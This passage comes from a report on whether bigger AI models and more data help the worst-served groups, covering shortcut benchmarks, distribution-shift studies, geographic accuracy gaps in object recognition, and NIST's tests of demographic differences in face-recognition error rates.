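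The researchers fine-tuned pretrained models with between 3.4 million and 101 million parameters. With suitable balancing, larger models were more accurate on the worst group, by up to 12 points if they fitted all their training data and up to 40 points if they did not. Without balancing, or with the wrong kind, larger models did no better on the worst group, and sometimes did worse. Accuracy fell most sharply on CivilComments, which tests whether models can identify toxic online comments and where they can use the mention of a group, such as women or Muslims, as a shortcut.

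Which kind of balancing works depends on whether the rare group has the more common or the less common answer. In CelebA, blond men have the less common answer, so discarding people without blond hair increases blond men's share of the data. In Waterbirds, landbirds on water have the more common answer. Discarding about 70% of landbirds to match the number of waterbirds removes most of this group, and worst-group accuracy falls. Showing the model examples of the less common answer more often raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA and CivilComments at first, but that accuracy then collapsed during long training, probably because the model memorised the few minority examples it saw repeatedly.

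LaBonte and colleagues also repeated Pham and colleagues' experiments with balanced answers. On Waterbirds, increasing model size now helped the worst group much more. On CelebA, balancing raised worst-group accuracy at every size but did not change the trend with size. On MultiNLI, which already has equal numbers of each answer, size helped the worst group a great deal. Even the largest models did not fit all of the MultiNLI training data, so they could not rely on memorising every exception. These results are consistent with the memorisation account, in which a larger model is harmful mainly when the data makes the shortcut the easiest way to fit every example.

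### 194 vision-language models

These experiments used fairly small models trained for a single task. People often use vision-language models, such as CLIP, without training them further. To classify a picture, such a model compares it with several captions and picks the closest match. Sarridis and colleagues tested 194 public models of this kind, with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters and training sets of 13 million to 12.8 billion image-text pairs.

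They calculated rank correlations, which are 1 if two rankings of the models are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

| Property of the model | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst-group accuracy | UrbanCars worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Number of training pairs | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Larger models were usually better at recognising ordinary objects. They were also more accurate for the worst group when there was one shortcut, though less reliably. When there were two shortcuts, model size was almost unrelated to worst-group accuracy. The size of the training set remained a useful guide to accuracy on all three tests.

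The results within UrbanCars suggest why. The correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.52 for images where both the background and the nearby object fitted the car, but only 0.16 where both conflicted with it. Accuracy therefore rose more consistently with model size when the shortcuts gave the right answer. The correlations between training set size and accuracy were almost equal in the two cases, at 0.53 and 0.54.

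The 0.05 correlation depends partly on how the captions are worded. When Sarridis and colleagues used a different set of 80 templates, the correlation between model size and worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars rose to 0.19. That is weak, but with 194 models it is unlikely to be due to chance. The correlation with training data rose to 0.49.

Larger models may also differ from smaller ones in their design or training data, so correlations cannot isolate the effect of size. Sarridis and colleagues therefore compared every pair of models within 11 sets that differed only in size, for a total of 26 comparisons. As noted earlier, the larger model averaged 2.6 points higher on ImageNet and 4.2 points lower for the worst group on UrbanCars. It did better on ImageNet in 25 of the 26 comparisons. On CelebA, the larger model's worst-group accuracy was lower in 16 comparisons and higher in 10, with an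 average loss of 0.6 points.

The larger model did better in 12 of the 26 UrbanCars comparisons, worse in 13 and the same in one, so the average loss is weak evidence that size does harm. Individual comparisons ranged from a loss of 48 points to a gain of 35, and many share a model, so they are not independent. In one set of four models, worst-group accuracy was 72.8%, 48.8%, 70.0% and 78.4%, from smallest to largest.

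The average loss comes entirely from two related model families, SigLIP and SigLIP2, which were both trained on a Google dataset called WebLI. Their nine comparisons show an average loss of about 15 points, while the other 17 show an average gain of about 1.5 points. In all five SigLIP and SigLIP2 sets, the second-smallest model was at least 10 points worse than the smallest. Something about these models or their data may make greater size harmful.

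Some of the variation is probably noise. Most of the worst-group accuracies on UrbanCars are multiples of 0.8 points, which suggests that each group has only about 125 test images. An accuracy near 50% measured on 125 images has a margin of error of about 9 points either way. Noise of that size could explain many of the smaller changes but not a loss of 48 points.

There is much stronger evidence that increasing model size does not reliably help the worst-served group. Three of the models scored between 83% and 85% on ImageNet, but their worst-group accuracies on UrbanCars were 31.2%, 73.6% and 86.4%. Someone choosing among them by average accuracy would learn almost nothing about how well they serve the worst group.

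### More data and better data

One series of datasets in the same study, CommonPool, comes close to changing only the amount of data. It consists of unfiltered image-text pairs from the web and has four sizes.

| Training pairs | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst-group accuracy | UrbanCars worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 million | 3.8% | 44.4% | 21.2% |
| 128 million | 23.8% | 40.6% | 40.7% |
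| 1 billion | 54.0% | 52.7% | 62.0% |
| 12.8 billion | 74.7% | 82.1% | 60.8% |

On UrbanCars, worst-group accuracy nearly tripled and then stopped rising, while ImageNet accuracy rose another 21 points. The worst group's error appears to have reached a floor that more data does not lower, although the models trained on the larger collections may also have been larger. Worst-group accuracy did not level off in this way on CelebA.

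The choice of data may matter as much as the amount. Developers *curate* a dataset when they select image-text pairs for quality instead of keeping whatever they find on the web. Models trained on DFNDR-2B, a curated dataset of about 2 billion pairs, had an average worst-group accuracy of 78.7% on UrbanCars. Models trained on CommonCrawl-2.5B, an unfiltered dataset of similar size, averaged 54.1%. Sarridis and colleagues attribute this 25-point difference to curation alone.

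Their other results make that hard to accept. Models trained on DataComp-1B, a filtered dataset, and CommonPool-1B, an unfiltered one of the same size, both averaged 62.0% on UrbanCars. Filtering seems to have helped on other benchmarks, since the DataComp models were 23 points better on ImageNet and 28 points better for the worst group in CelebA. But models trained on MetaCLIP2-2.5B, which is also curated, averaged only 49.7% on UrbanCars, below those trained on the unfiltered CommonCrawl-2.5B.

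Besides selecting pairs for DFNDR-2B, its developers also added the outputs of other models to the training examples, a step called dataset reinforcement. Models trained on DFN-2B, which was filtered by a similar method but without that step, averaged 62.8%, so the step or the design of the models could account for much of the 25 points. In seven sets of models that shared a design, larger and curated datasets still tended to give better results. Curation probably helps, but the 25-point difference is a poor estimate of how much.

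### Shortcuts in ordinary photographs

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, looked for shortcuts that occur naturally. They started with image questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly and kept those where a misleading feature seemed to have caused the error. In one example, a person holds an umbrella in bright sunshine and the model answers that it is raining. They found 124 such shortcuts and generated ten new images for each.

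The three pairs of smaller and larger models below had different results.

| Smaller → larger model | Ordinary questions | Questions with a shortcut | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 11 billion → 90 billion parameters | 73.1% → 78.2% | 42.6% → 38.1% | 30 → 40 points |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion → 32 billion parameters | 79.8% → 77.6% | 42.8% → 42.4% | 37 → 35 points |
| GPT-4o mini → GPT-4o | 73.6% → 82.7% | 23.4% → 47.0% | 50 → 36 points |

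The gap widened for Llama, barely changed for Qwen and narrowed for GPT-4o. OpenAI does not publish the size or training data of its models, so the GPT-4o pair may differ in more than size. All of these models are several generations old by late 2026, but the results show that models much larger than those in the CLIP experiments can still depend heavily on shortcuts.

### From shortcuts to groups of people

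A high error for blond men means that a model often fails to recognise blond hair when the person is a man. This is weak evidence of whether the model works worse for men overall, and few people would call blond men an underserved population. The closest real equivalent is a gap in one kind of error, as when the census model missed high earners more often if they were women.

Some real gaps come from shortcuts. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) cites hate-speech detectors that rely on differences in dialect and therefore wrongly flag some speakers more often, and chest X-ray models that depend on features of the scanner and fail at new hospitals. The experiments on model size should be informative about cases like these.

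Other gaps have different causes. A speech recogniser may fail on a language because it was trained on too little of it, even if the training data contains no misleading pattern. Sagawa and colleagues point out that real groups can also differ in how noisy their labels are, which would give them different minimum error rates. These tests were not designed to include either cause.

Bell and colleagues propose a way to measure how much of a group's difficulty comes from a shortcut. They train one model in the ordinary way and another with extra weight on small groups, and compare how well each predicts the right answers for the worst group:

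*K* = log (probability of the right answers under the reweighted model ÷ probability under the ordinary model)

Discouraging the shortcut helps the worst group if *K* is well above zero. If *K* is near or below zero, the group's problem probably has another cause. *K* was 2.39 for CelebA, 1.32 for Waterbirds and 1.35 for a collection of chest X-rays.

It was low for Dollar Street, a set of photographs of household objects from around the world, so shortcuts are unlikely to be the main reason image models do worse on the photographs from outside Western countries. Three methods for removing shortcuts that had done well on other tests all reached about 59% accuracy for the worst-served region, so the choice of method made almost no difference.

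The tests also rank training methods differently. The method that did best on Waterbirds was second-worst on NICO++, another image test. Bell and colleagues expect a valid test's ranking to agree more closely with those of tests of similar difficulty, but MultiNLI's did not, and its *K* was −0.15. The improvement that both Pham and LaBonte found on MultiNLI may therefore reflect better general language ability more than resistance to shortcuts.

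Anyone applying these experiments to a real population should first check whether giving its members extra weight in training improves the model's results for them. If it does not, the effect of model size on results for waterbirds on land is a poor guide to its effect on results for that population.

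## Do gains on standard tests carry over to other places and populations?

Developers usually test a model on examples from the same source as its training data, but people then use it on other data, such as photographs from another country or scans from another hospital. A difference between the training data and the data a model is used on is called a *distribution shift*. People who are scarce in the training data face such a shift whenever they use the model, so research on these shifts helps show who benefits when scores on a standard test rise.

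### Accuracy along a straight line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from simple statistical methods to neural networks, and measured their accuracy on two kinds of test. The standard test used data from the same source as the training data, and the shifted test used data from elsewhere. When the researchers converted both accuracies to probits and plotted one against the other, the models often fell almost exactly on a straight line.

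The *probit* of an accuracy is the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area to its left. An accuracy of 50% has a probit of 0, 84% has a probit of 1 and 98% has a probit of 2. Equal steps in probits are therefore smaller steps in accuracy near the extremes. Moving from 0 to 1 takes 34 points of accuracy, but moving from 1 to 2 takes only 14. The line has the form

probit(shifted accuracy) = slope × probit(standard accuracy) + offset

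R² measures how closely points fit a line, and is 1 if they all lie exactly on it. For 219 models tested on ImageNet and on ImageNet-V2, a later test set built by closely following the original's method, R² was 0.996. The fit was looser for wildlife photographs from cameras in new locations, at 0.88 for pretrained models and 0.54 for models trained from scratch.

One of the tests is directly relevant to gaps between places because it scored each model on the world region where it did worst. It used satellite images from 2002 to 2013 for training and images from 2016 to 2018 for the shifted test. Models that did better on the older images also did better on the newer images of their worst region (R² = 0.984 across 162 models).

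Model size and the amount of training data did not change the line. Miller and colleagues trained models on random samples of between 1% and 80% of a dataset, and the models trained on less data fell lower on the same line. If the lines hold for groups of people, adding more data of the same kind should predictably improve results for everyone, but it would not necessarily make those results more equal.

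### What a constant lag implies

Suppose the line has a slope of 1 and accuracy on the shifted test is always 0.5 probits lower.

| Standard accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Absolute gap | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9.0% | 11.0 points | 1.1 |
| 60% | 40.3% | 19.7 points | 1.5 |
| 80% | 63.4% | 16.6 points | 1.8 |
| 95% | 87.4% | 7.6 points | 2.5 |
| 99% | 96.6% | 2.4 points | 3.4 |

The absolute gap grows until standard accuracy reaches about 60% and then shrinks. Comparing models at 20% and 60% would therefore show the gap widening, while comparing models at 80% and 99% would show it nearly closing, even though the lag never changes. The error ratio rises at every step and has no upper limit.

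The same arithmetic applies if the two columns represent two groups of people. Errors fall for both groups, but always by a larger proportion for the better-served group.

The slope matters a great deal at high accuracy. If it were 1.2 instead of 1, with the same offset, the two accuracies would meet at 99.4%. If it is below 1, the lag in probits grows as models improve. Miller and colleagues show how such a slope could arise in a simplified task, in which a model separates two classes that form round clouds of points. The shift changes the distance between the clouds' centres and how widely the points spread, and it also pushes the centres in a random direction. When the data has many dimensions, that push is almost certain to be nearly at right angles to whatever direction a model relies on, so it has little effect. What remains is a line through 50% on both tests, with

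slope = relative change in distance ÷ relative change in spread

If the centres end up at 70% of their original distance and the spread stays the same, the slope is 0.7. A model that scores 80% on the standard test then scores 72% on the shifted test, and one that scores 99% on the standard test scores 95%. The error rate on the shifted test is 1.4 times the standard error rate for the first model and 5.2 times for the second.

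### Effective robustness

Because shifted accuracy tends to rise with standard accuracy, a better score on a shifted test may only mean that a model is better in general. *Effective robustness*, a measure that Taori and colleagues introduced in 2020, subtracts this general improvement:

effective robustness = shifted accuracy − the shifted accuracy that the line predicts

In the worked example, the line predicts that a model with a standard accuracy of 80% will score 63.4% on the new test. If it scores 70% instead, its effective robustness is 6.6 points. A model's standard accuracy can rise from 20% to 99% with no gain in effective robustness if the model stays on the line.

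Years of research on training methods produced little effective robustness, but CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, had a lot. Most ImageNet models lost about 12 points on ImageNet-V2, while CLIP models lost about 6. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tested five possible reasons for CLIP's robustness, including its much larger training set and its use of captions instead of category labels.

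To isolate the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained one model on the photographs and captions and another on the same photographs and category labels. Both models stayed close to the line for ordinary ImageNet models. In another experiment, they trained a model on a varied collection of 15 million Flickr photographs without a language model, and it was about as accurate as one trained with CLIP's method. They conclude that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from the variety of its training images. Training set size did not explain the robustness, because earlier experiments found that training on random samples of a dataset changed accuracy but not effective robustness.

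More data from the same source therefore moves a model along its line, while data from more varied sources can move it to a higher one. This fits the earlier evidence that it matters whose data a developer adds. But the shifts on which CLIP did well were mostly re-collected photographs, sketches, artworks and objects in unusual positions, so these results do not show how well it works in homes outside rich countries.

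### Lines that scatter, bend or reverse

Accuracy on familiar data sometimes has no linear relationship to accuracy on new data. Miller and colleagues found this with images of breast tissue, where models had to detect cancer in samples from a hospital absent from the training data. Among models that were 95% accurate on samples from familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is no better than chance, to 95%.

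Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023) studied the same tissue images in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. They retrained the last layer of each of ten pretrained networks many times, varying the random starting point and the length of training. For most of the networks, the versions that did better on images from familiar hospitals did worse on images from the new one. This pattern wasn't visible when all ten networks were plotted together, because they differed so much from one another. The researchers found similar reversals in four of five other datasets and argue that earlier studies missed them by comparing too narrow a range of models. The reversals in the tissue images were clearest among models deliberately trained to rely on different features, so such reversals may be less common in ordinary development.

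Wrong labels can also reverse the relationship between accuracy on standard and shifted tests. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, trained more than 400 models on satellite images in which the region partly predicted the answer. With correct labels, models that did better on the standard test also did better on the shifted one. When the researchers made half the labels unreliable and trained models until they fitted every example, models that did better on the standard test did worse on the shifted one.

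Memorisation is again part of the explanation. To fit a wrong label, a model has to use irrelevant details of the image, and those details may differ in another region. If the share of wrong labels stays constant, a larger dataset contains more of them and gives the model more such details to rely on. In a simulation by Sanyal and colleagues, adding data always raised standard accuracy, but it lowered accuracy on shifted data if some labels were wrong.

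This shows that more data can harm people in other places, but few datasets have so many wrong labels. When training stopped before the satellite models had memorised everything, the two accuracies rose together again, though less closely than with correct labels.

The relationship between accuracy on two groups in the same dataset can also be curved. Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy on the Curve*, trained 500 models on each of several datasets in which one group typically supplied 90% of the examples and another 10%. They plotted accuracy on the majority against accuracy on the minority and found a crescent instead of a straight line. In some parts of the crescent, models that did better on the majority consistently did worse on the minority. Overall accuracy can still rise in those parts, even on a test split evenly between the two groups. The curve was more pronounced in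 data that contained a shortcut, and a stronger shortcut made it more pronounced still.

These curves also make one useful way of estimating accuracy less reliable. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) found that the rate at which two models agree often follows nearly the same line as their accuracy, so an evaluator could estimate accuracy in a new population without collecting correct answers there. But when Liang and colleagues tried this kind of method on data with shortcuts, it consistently overestimated accuracy. Evaluators who lack labelled data for a neglected group are the most likely to need such a method, and they would also find it hard to notice the overestimate.

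### Are researchers using the right tests?

Two papers from 2025 argue that the straight lines partly reflect which tests researchers use and how they average the results. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) find that a shifted test can reveal a model's dependence on a shortcut only if the shortcut becomes misleading in the new data. If it becomes misleading enough, the line disappears. Most of the leading tests still show the line, which suggests that they contain no such change.

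Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of a model that labels any animal on grass as a cow. Testing the model on photographs of cows in other green fields would not reveal the mistake, even if the photographs came from another country.

The other paper, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues' *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025), looks for failures inside the existing tests. They trained hundreds or thousands of models per dataset and used an algorithm to search each shifted test for examples on which the better models did worse. For chest X-rays, they trained models on four collections and tested them on a fifth. The correlation between standard and shifted accuracy was 0.86 across all 71,433 test images, but −0.60 in a subset of 55,000 (77%).

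An algorithm that searches for a negative correlation might find one by chance, so the researchers checked the subsets on models not used in the search. Randomly chosen images kept the positive correlation. The images that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so the subsets were not just collections of difficult cases. The subsets ranged from 6% of a test with drawings and photographs to about half of a test with online comments and more than three-quarters of the chest X-rays.

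A negative correlation does not show how much accuracy is lost. Average accuracy can rise only if each point lost on 77% of the X-rays comes with a gain of more than three points on the other 23%, so the losses on the larger subset may be small. Marzyeh Ghassemi, a co-author, makes a stronger claim in MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, saying that the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". That range matches the sizes of the largest subsets with a correlation of about −0.3. A correlation that weak has many exceptions, so the best model overall is not necessarily the worst for the subset.

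The dispute is partly about which shifts are common in practice, because standard accuracy looks like a good guide to researchers who test only mild shifts and a poor one to those who use only tests where results fall off the line. Researchers disagree less about specialised training methods. According to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), a comparison of 14 methods found that most of the improvements their developers had reported came from inconsistent testing. On a later set of ten real-world datasets, even methods that did very well on artificial tests still performed much worse under shift.

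### Household objects around the world

Much of the evidence on gaps between places comes from Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household objects in 264 homes across 54 countries. It also records each family's monthly income, adjusted for purchasing power. DeVries, Misra and colleagues (2019) used it in *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* to test commercial systems from Amazon, Clarifai, Google, IBM and Microsoft, and one network trained on public data. They counted an answer as correct if any of a system's top five guesses matched the object.

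All six systems were more accurate on photographs from richer homes. Accuracy was about 10 percentage points lower for families with incomes below $50 a month than for those with incomes above $3,500, and about 15 points lower in Somalia and Burkina Faso than in the United States. One system suggested cheese, bread and cake for a photograph of soap from a home in Nepal.

DeVries and colleagues give two likely reasons. ImageNet and two other widely used collections contain very few photographs from Africa, India, China and South-East Asia relative to those regions' populations. Dataset builders also tend to search the web in English, and the same searches in Hindi return visibly different pictures.

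The objects themselves also vary between poorer and richer homes. *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (2023) found that photos of nappies differed most in colour, shape and texture, and photos of kitchen sinks in shape, camera angle and background. This fits the earlier finding that discouraging shortcuts did little for the worst-served region on Dollar Street, since a model that has rarely seen a certain kind of sink still has to learn what it looks like.

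### Has progress reached these homes?

Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2023), in *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?*, tested 98 image models, from older networks to CLIP models trained on 2 billion image-text pairs. The test images came from a version of Dollar Street with 38,000 images and a newer collection, GeoDE, with 61,000 images of 40 kinds of object from six regions. Each collection has a similar number of images from each region.

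The researchers first measured how much accuracy on each test rose for every one-point gain on ImageNet. It rose by 0.53 points on Dollar Street, compared with 1.18 on ImageNet-V2 and an average of 1.44 on three tests with sketches, artworks and objects in unusual positions. They describe progress on standard tests as up to 2.5 times as fast as progress across geography.

That ratio depends partly on how low the scores are. In the constant-lag example, the shifted score rises by about 0.8 points per standard point between 20% and 60%, but by 1.6 points between 80% and 95%. If the lag is 1.5 probits, the shifted score rises only from 7% to 32% as the standard score rises from 50% to 85%, or about 0.7 points per standard point. Accuracy on Dollar Street was low, so some of the slow progress may reflect a large but constant lag. Either way, 10 extra points on ImageNet brought only about five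 on Dollar Street.

Richards and colleagues then measured the absolute gap in accuracy between Europe, the best-served region, and Africa, the worst-served. On Dollar Street, accuracy rose almost twice as fast for Europe as for Africa, and the gap was roughly three times as large for the most accurate models as for the least accurate ones.

The tripling depends heavily on the weak models at the start. ResNets, an older family of networks, already had an average gap of 14.5 points on Dollar Street, compared with 17.0 for the best CLIP model. On GeoDE the corresponding gaps were 5.0 and 6.5 points, and the gap showed no clear trend as ImageNet accuracy rose. Larger models and models trained on larger datasets had wider gaps on average, but the margins of error were too wide to establish a trend.

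A constant lag could explain why the two collections gave different results. A model that recognises very little in any region cannot have a large gap in percentage points. One strong network, a vision transformer, scored only 23% on Dollar Street, and at that accuracy the absolute gap in the worked example is still growing. It scored 65% on GeoDE, which is near the accuracy where the gap peaks and so changes little. If a constant lag is the right explanation, the absolute gap on Dollar Street will eventually shrink as models improve, while the error ratio keeps rising. Checking this would require comparing each region's errors in probits.

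The labels also complicate the comparison. Models trained on ImageNet can only output its 1,000 categories, so the researchers matched each Dollar Street label to one of them. They matched "salt" to "salt shaker", "soap for hands and body" to "soap dispenser" and "medication" to "medicine cabinet". Photos of salt kept in a bag therefore lower a model's score even if it recognizes the bag. CLIP models can use any label, so the researchers gave them the original ones. This change in scoring may explain part of the difference between older and newer models.

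### Newer models

Wang and colleagues used the same two collections in their experiment with up to 100 billion image-text pairs. Increasing the training data from 1 billion to 100 billion pairs cut the largest model's error in recognising objects by a fifth on GeoDE, from 6.0% to 4.8%, but by only about a twentieth on Dollar Street, from 50.0% to 47.4%. The estimated floor for error on Dollar Street was about 44% at every dataset size, and the difference between richer and poorer homes stayed close to 30 points.

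Common ways of cleaning data may widen performance gaps between groups. Developers often use CLIP to score how well each image matches its caption and discard the poor matches. Wang and colleagues found that this filtering improves results on standard tests but removes many images from other cultures, and that the effect remained at the largest scale they tested.

*From Pixels to Places* (2025) tested more recent chat models on a different task, working out where a photograph was taken. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were almost always right about places in North America, Russia and Australia. Every model did well on the United States, Australia and Western Europe, but accuracy varied more elsewhere. This is only indirect evidence about household objects, because a model can recognise everything in a kitchen without being able to tell where in the world it is.

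In image generation, newer models can be less representative than older ones. *GeoDiv* (2026) examined pictures of ten subjects, such as houses and cars, that four image generators produced for 16 countries. Pictures from the newer generators varied less in both objects and backgrounds. Pictures of India, Nigeria and Colombia consistently showed poverty and disrepair. One generator, FLUX.1, produced more prosperous scenes, but they varied little.

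### Training on photographs from the homes themselves

Richards and colleagues also tried a small fix. They used Dollar Street photographs to retrain only the vision transformer's last layer, which turns the network's internal description of an image into an answer.

| | Dollar Street accuracy | Dollar Street gap | GeoDE accuracy | GeoDE gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 23.5% | 17.1 points | 65.4% | 4.9 points |
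| After | 76.8% | 5.5 points | 77.0% | 1.6 points |

The absolute gap fell by about two-thirds on both tests. On Dollar Street, the average error fell by about 70%, so the error ratio between Europe and Africa probably changed little. The GeoDE result is more encouraging because the gap shrank by two-thirds while the average error fell by only a third. The network had also not trained on GeoDE photographs, so it must have learned something that applied beyond the homes in Dollar Street.

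The earlier layers evidently contained most of the information needed to recognise these objects. After retraining, the network's error on Dollar Street was 23%, far below the 44% that Wang and colleagues estimated as the floor, however much web data was added. The two studies used different selections of photographs, so the figures are not directly comparable, but such a large gap suggests that much of the apparent floor comes from a mismatch between the labels and the objects in the homes.

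## What have two decades of face recognition tests shown?

Face recognition has one of the longest public test records of any AI system. For more than two decades, the US standards institute NIST has invited developers to submit algorithms and tested them on photographs the developers do not see. In the 2002 round, systems already recognised men more easily than women, and older adults more easily than younger ones.

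Systems have improved greatly since then. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a talk by a NIST scientist, shows two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match them, while algorithms from 2024 and 2025 found a strong match. Such failures have become much rarer, but systems still wrongly match two different people far more often in some groups than in others.

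### Two kinds of error and one threshold

A face recognition algorithm converts each photograph into a list of numbers and compares two lists to produce a similarity score. If the score reaches a *threshold*, the system reports a match. The *false match rate* is the share of comparisons between photographs of different people that reach the threshold. The *false non-match rate* is the share of comparisons between photographs of the same person that fall below it. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but causes more false non-matches.

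One-to-one verification compares one photograph with another, as a phone does when it checks its owner's face. A false non-match rejects the right person, which is usually an inconvenience that a second attempt can fix, while a false match lets in an impostor.

In a one-to-many search, the system compares one photograph with everyone in a database. The *false positive identification rate* (FPIR) is the share of searches that return a match even though the person is not in the database. If every comparison has the same false match rate (FMR), then

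FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^*N*

where *N* is the number of people in the database. When the rates are low, this is close to *N* × FMR. Grother gives the example of a casino that checks its visitors against 500 known cheats, with a false match rate of one in a million. An innocent visitor has a 1 in 2,000 chance of setting off an alarm, so 10,000 visitors would cause about five false alarms a day.

Police investigators often search without a threshold. The system returns a fixed number of the most similar faces, perhaps 50, and a person reviews them. Every search produces candidates, whether or not the right person is in the database, so the algorithm's false positive rate no longer matters and the outcome depends on the reviewer. Groups can still be treated unequally. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) cites evidence that people are often poor at comparing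 faces and that their accuracy depends partly on their own race and sex and those of the person in the photograph.

### Why the two errors have different causes

False non-matches depend heavily on the quality of the photograph. NIST's examples are poor lighting, which can underexpose dark skin, and a camera that nobody adjusts for very tall or short people. Sirotin (2021) found that in at least 43% of 148 commercial systems, scores for photographs of the same person varied with demographic traits. Sirotin linked the higher scores of people with lighter faces to the camera's sensor and, more tentatively, the lower scores of taller people to the camera's height. Men also had higher scores than women, apparently because women's appearance changed more between photographs.

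NIST's 2019 results also suggest that the way photographs are taken affects the gaps between groups. In police mugshots, which photographers take with a standard set-up, false non-matches were rarest for Black people. In border photographs, which officers take quickly and under worse conditions, false non-matches were generally more common for people born in Africa and the Caribbean. The two sets of photographs show different populations, but the reversal would be hard to explain if the algorithms were simply worse at recognising dark-skinned faces.

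False matches occur when an algorithm gives two different people's faces a high similarity score, which can happen even with excellent photographs. Identical twins are the extreme case. According to NIST, an algorithm can also give systematically higher scores to pairs of strangers from one group than to pairs from another, and this can happen because the training data includes too few faces from the first group. The algorithm may have learned too little about the features that distinguish that group's members from one another.

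The best evidence for the role of training data comes from algorithms developed in China. Most algorithms in the 2019 tests had high false match rates for East Asian people, but several Chinese ones had low rates, sometimes lower than for white people. Chinese developers presumably train on more East Asian faces, but NIST did not examine the algorithms' training data or try to establish causes.

Poor images can also cause false matches. Grother shows that an algorithm can give two different people a high similarity score if one picture is only 32 by 24 pixels, and that false matches become more common as a face turns away from the camera. Live surveillance can therefore involve both poor images and differences between groups. The US Federal Trade Commission found that a system used by the pharmacy chain Rite Aid produced thousands of false matches, and it banned the company from using face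 surveillance for five years.

### The 2019 report

Grother and colleagues tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs came from US police, visa, immigration and border records. Most of these records did not list race, so the researchers used country of birth as an approximation.

| | False matches | False non-matches |
|---|---|---|
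| Typical difference between groups | 10 to more than 100 times | Less than 3 times |
| Region of birth | Highest for West African, East African and East Asian people, lowest for Eastern Europeans | Depends on the photographs |
| Sex | 2 to 5 times higher for women | Often higher for women, with many exceptions |
| Age | Highest for the oldest and youngest people | Often higher for younger people |

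In the US mugshots, false match rates were highest for American Indians.

These tests measured face recognition, which is a different task from guessing a person's gender, as *Gender Shades* tested. Critics had often cited that study as evidence against face recognition.

Grother and colleagues also explain why earlier research tended to miss the larger of the two gaps. Most academic studies compared false non-matches after setting the false match rate to the same level for every group, which amounts to giving each group its own threshold. Real systems nearly always use one threshold for everyone, partly because they usually cannot adjust it for the person in the picture. The academic method therefore hides differences in false matches and gives misleading figures for false non-matches.

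People drew very different conclusions from the report. *The Critics Were Wrong* (2020), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, argued that the best algorithms were neither racist nor sexist. It pointed out that 17 of the most accurate one-to-one algorithms had false non-match rates of at most 0.49% for Black women and 0.85% for white men. Those figures are good evidence that the best algorithms had nearly eliminated the gap in false non-matches, but that gap was small to begin with, and the figures don't cover false matches.

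The Security Industry Association, the industry's trade body, also argued that a large ratio between two groups' error rates can hide how low both rates are. Its *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* discusses an algorithm with a false match rate of 0.1% for Black women, ten times the rate for white men. The absolute gap is only 0.09 percentage points.

That reply is reasonable for someone unlocking a phone, since few strangers will ever try. It is weaker for a database search, because a tiny gap per comparison can become a large one over many comparisons. If the same algorithm and threshold were used to search a database of 1,000 people from the same group as the person in the photograph, the chance of at least one false match would be about 10% for white men and 63% for Black women. An operator would normally choose a stricter threshold for such a search.

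### Search algorithms with little or no gap

Some of the search algorithms in the 2019 tests had no detectable differences in false positives between groups. They came from Idemia, NEC, Aware, Toshiba, Tevian and Real Networks. NEC's algorithm was also, on many measures, the most accurate that NIST had tested, so an algorithm can be highly accurate and have similar false positive rates across groups.

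A search algorithm has an advantage here because it can use the whole database. If a photograph resembles hundreds of people in the database, a high score for any one of them is weak evidence of a match, and the algorithm can lower the score accordingly. The 2019 results are consistent with such a correction, because the false positive rates of the algorithms without a gap barely rose as the database grew, whereas the formula above predicts a steady increase.

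For other algorithms, the gap depends partly on who is in the database. Grother gives an example with two groups whose members never match each other. The first group has a false match rate of 1 in 100,000 and 20,000 people in the database, and the second has a rate of 1 in 10 million and 80,000 people. If the system searches for 1,000 people from each group who are not in the database, it produces about 200 false positives for the first group and 8 for the second. The gap is 100-fold per comparison but only 25-fold per search, because the second group has four times as many people in the database.

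NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, last updated in December 2025, describes search tests on a database of about 350,000 people in eight groups of unequal size. In one result it highlights, the false positive rate was about 200 times higher for East Asian women than for Eastern European women. In another, the rate was about 19 times higher for West African women.

The database contains 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 Eastern European women and 10,675 West African women. If false matches mostly occur within a group, the larger number of East Asian women explains a factor of about 3.4 in their difference from Eastern European women, leaving a roughly 60-fold difference per comparison. West African women had fewer people to match with, so their 19-fold difference per search implies an approximately 50-fold difference per comparison. Most of the gap between the two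 results in the table therefore comes from the make-up of the database.

The same guide highlights a result in which no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women. So, as in 2019, a buyer can find an algorithm with a fairly small gap, but a well-known product will not necessarily have a small gap.

### One algorithm at one threshold

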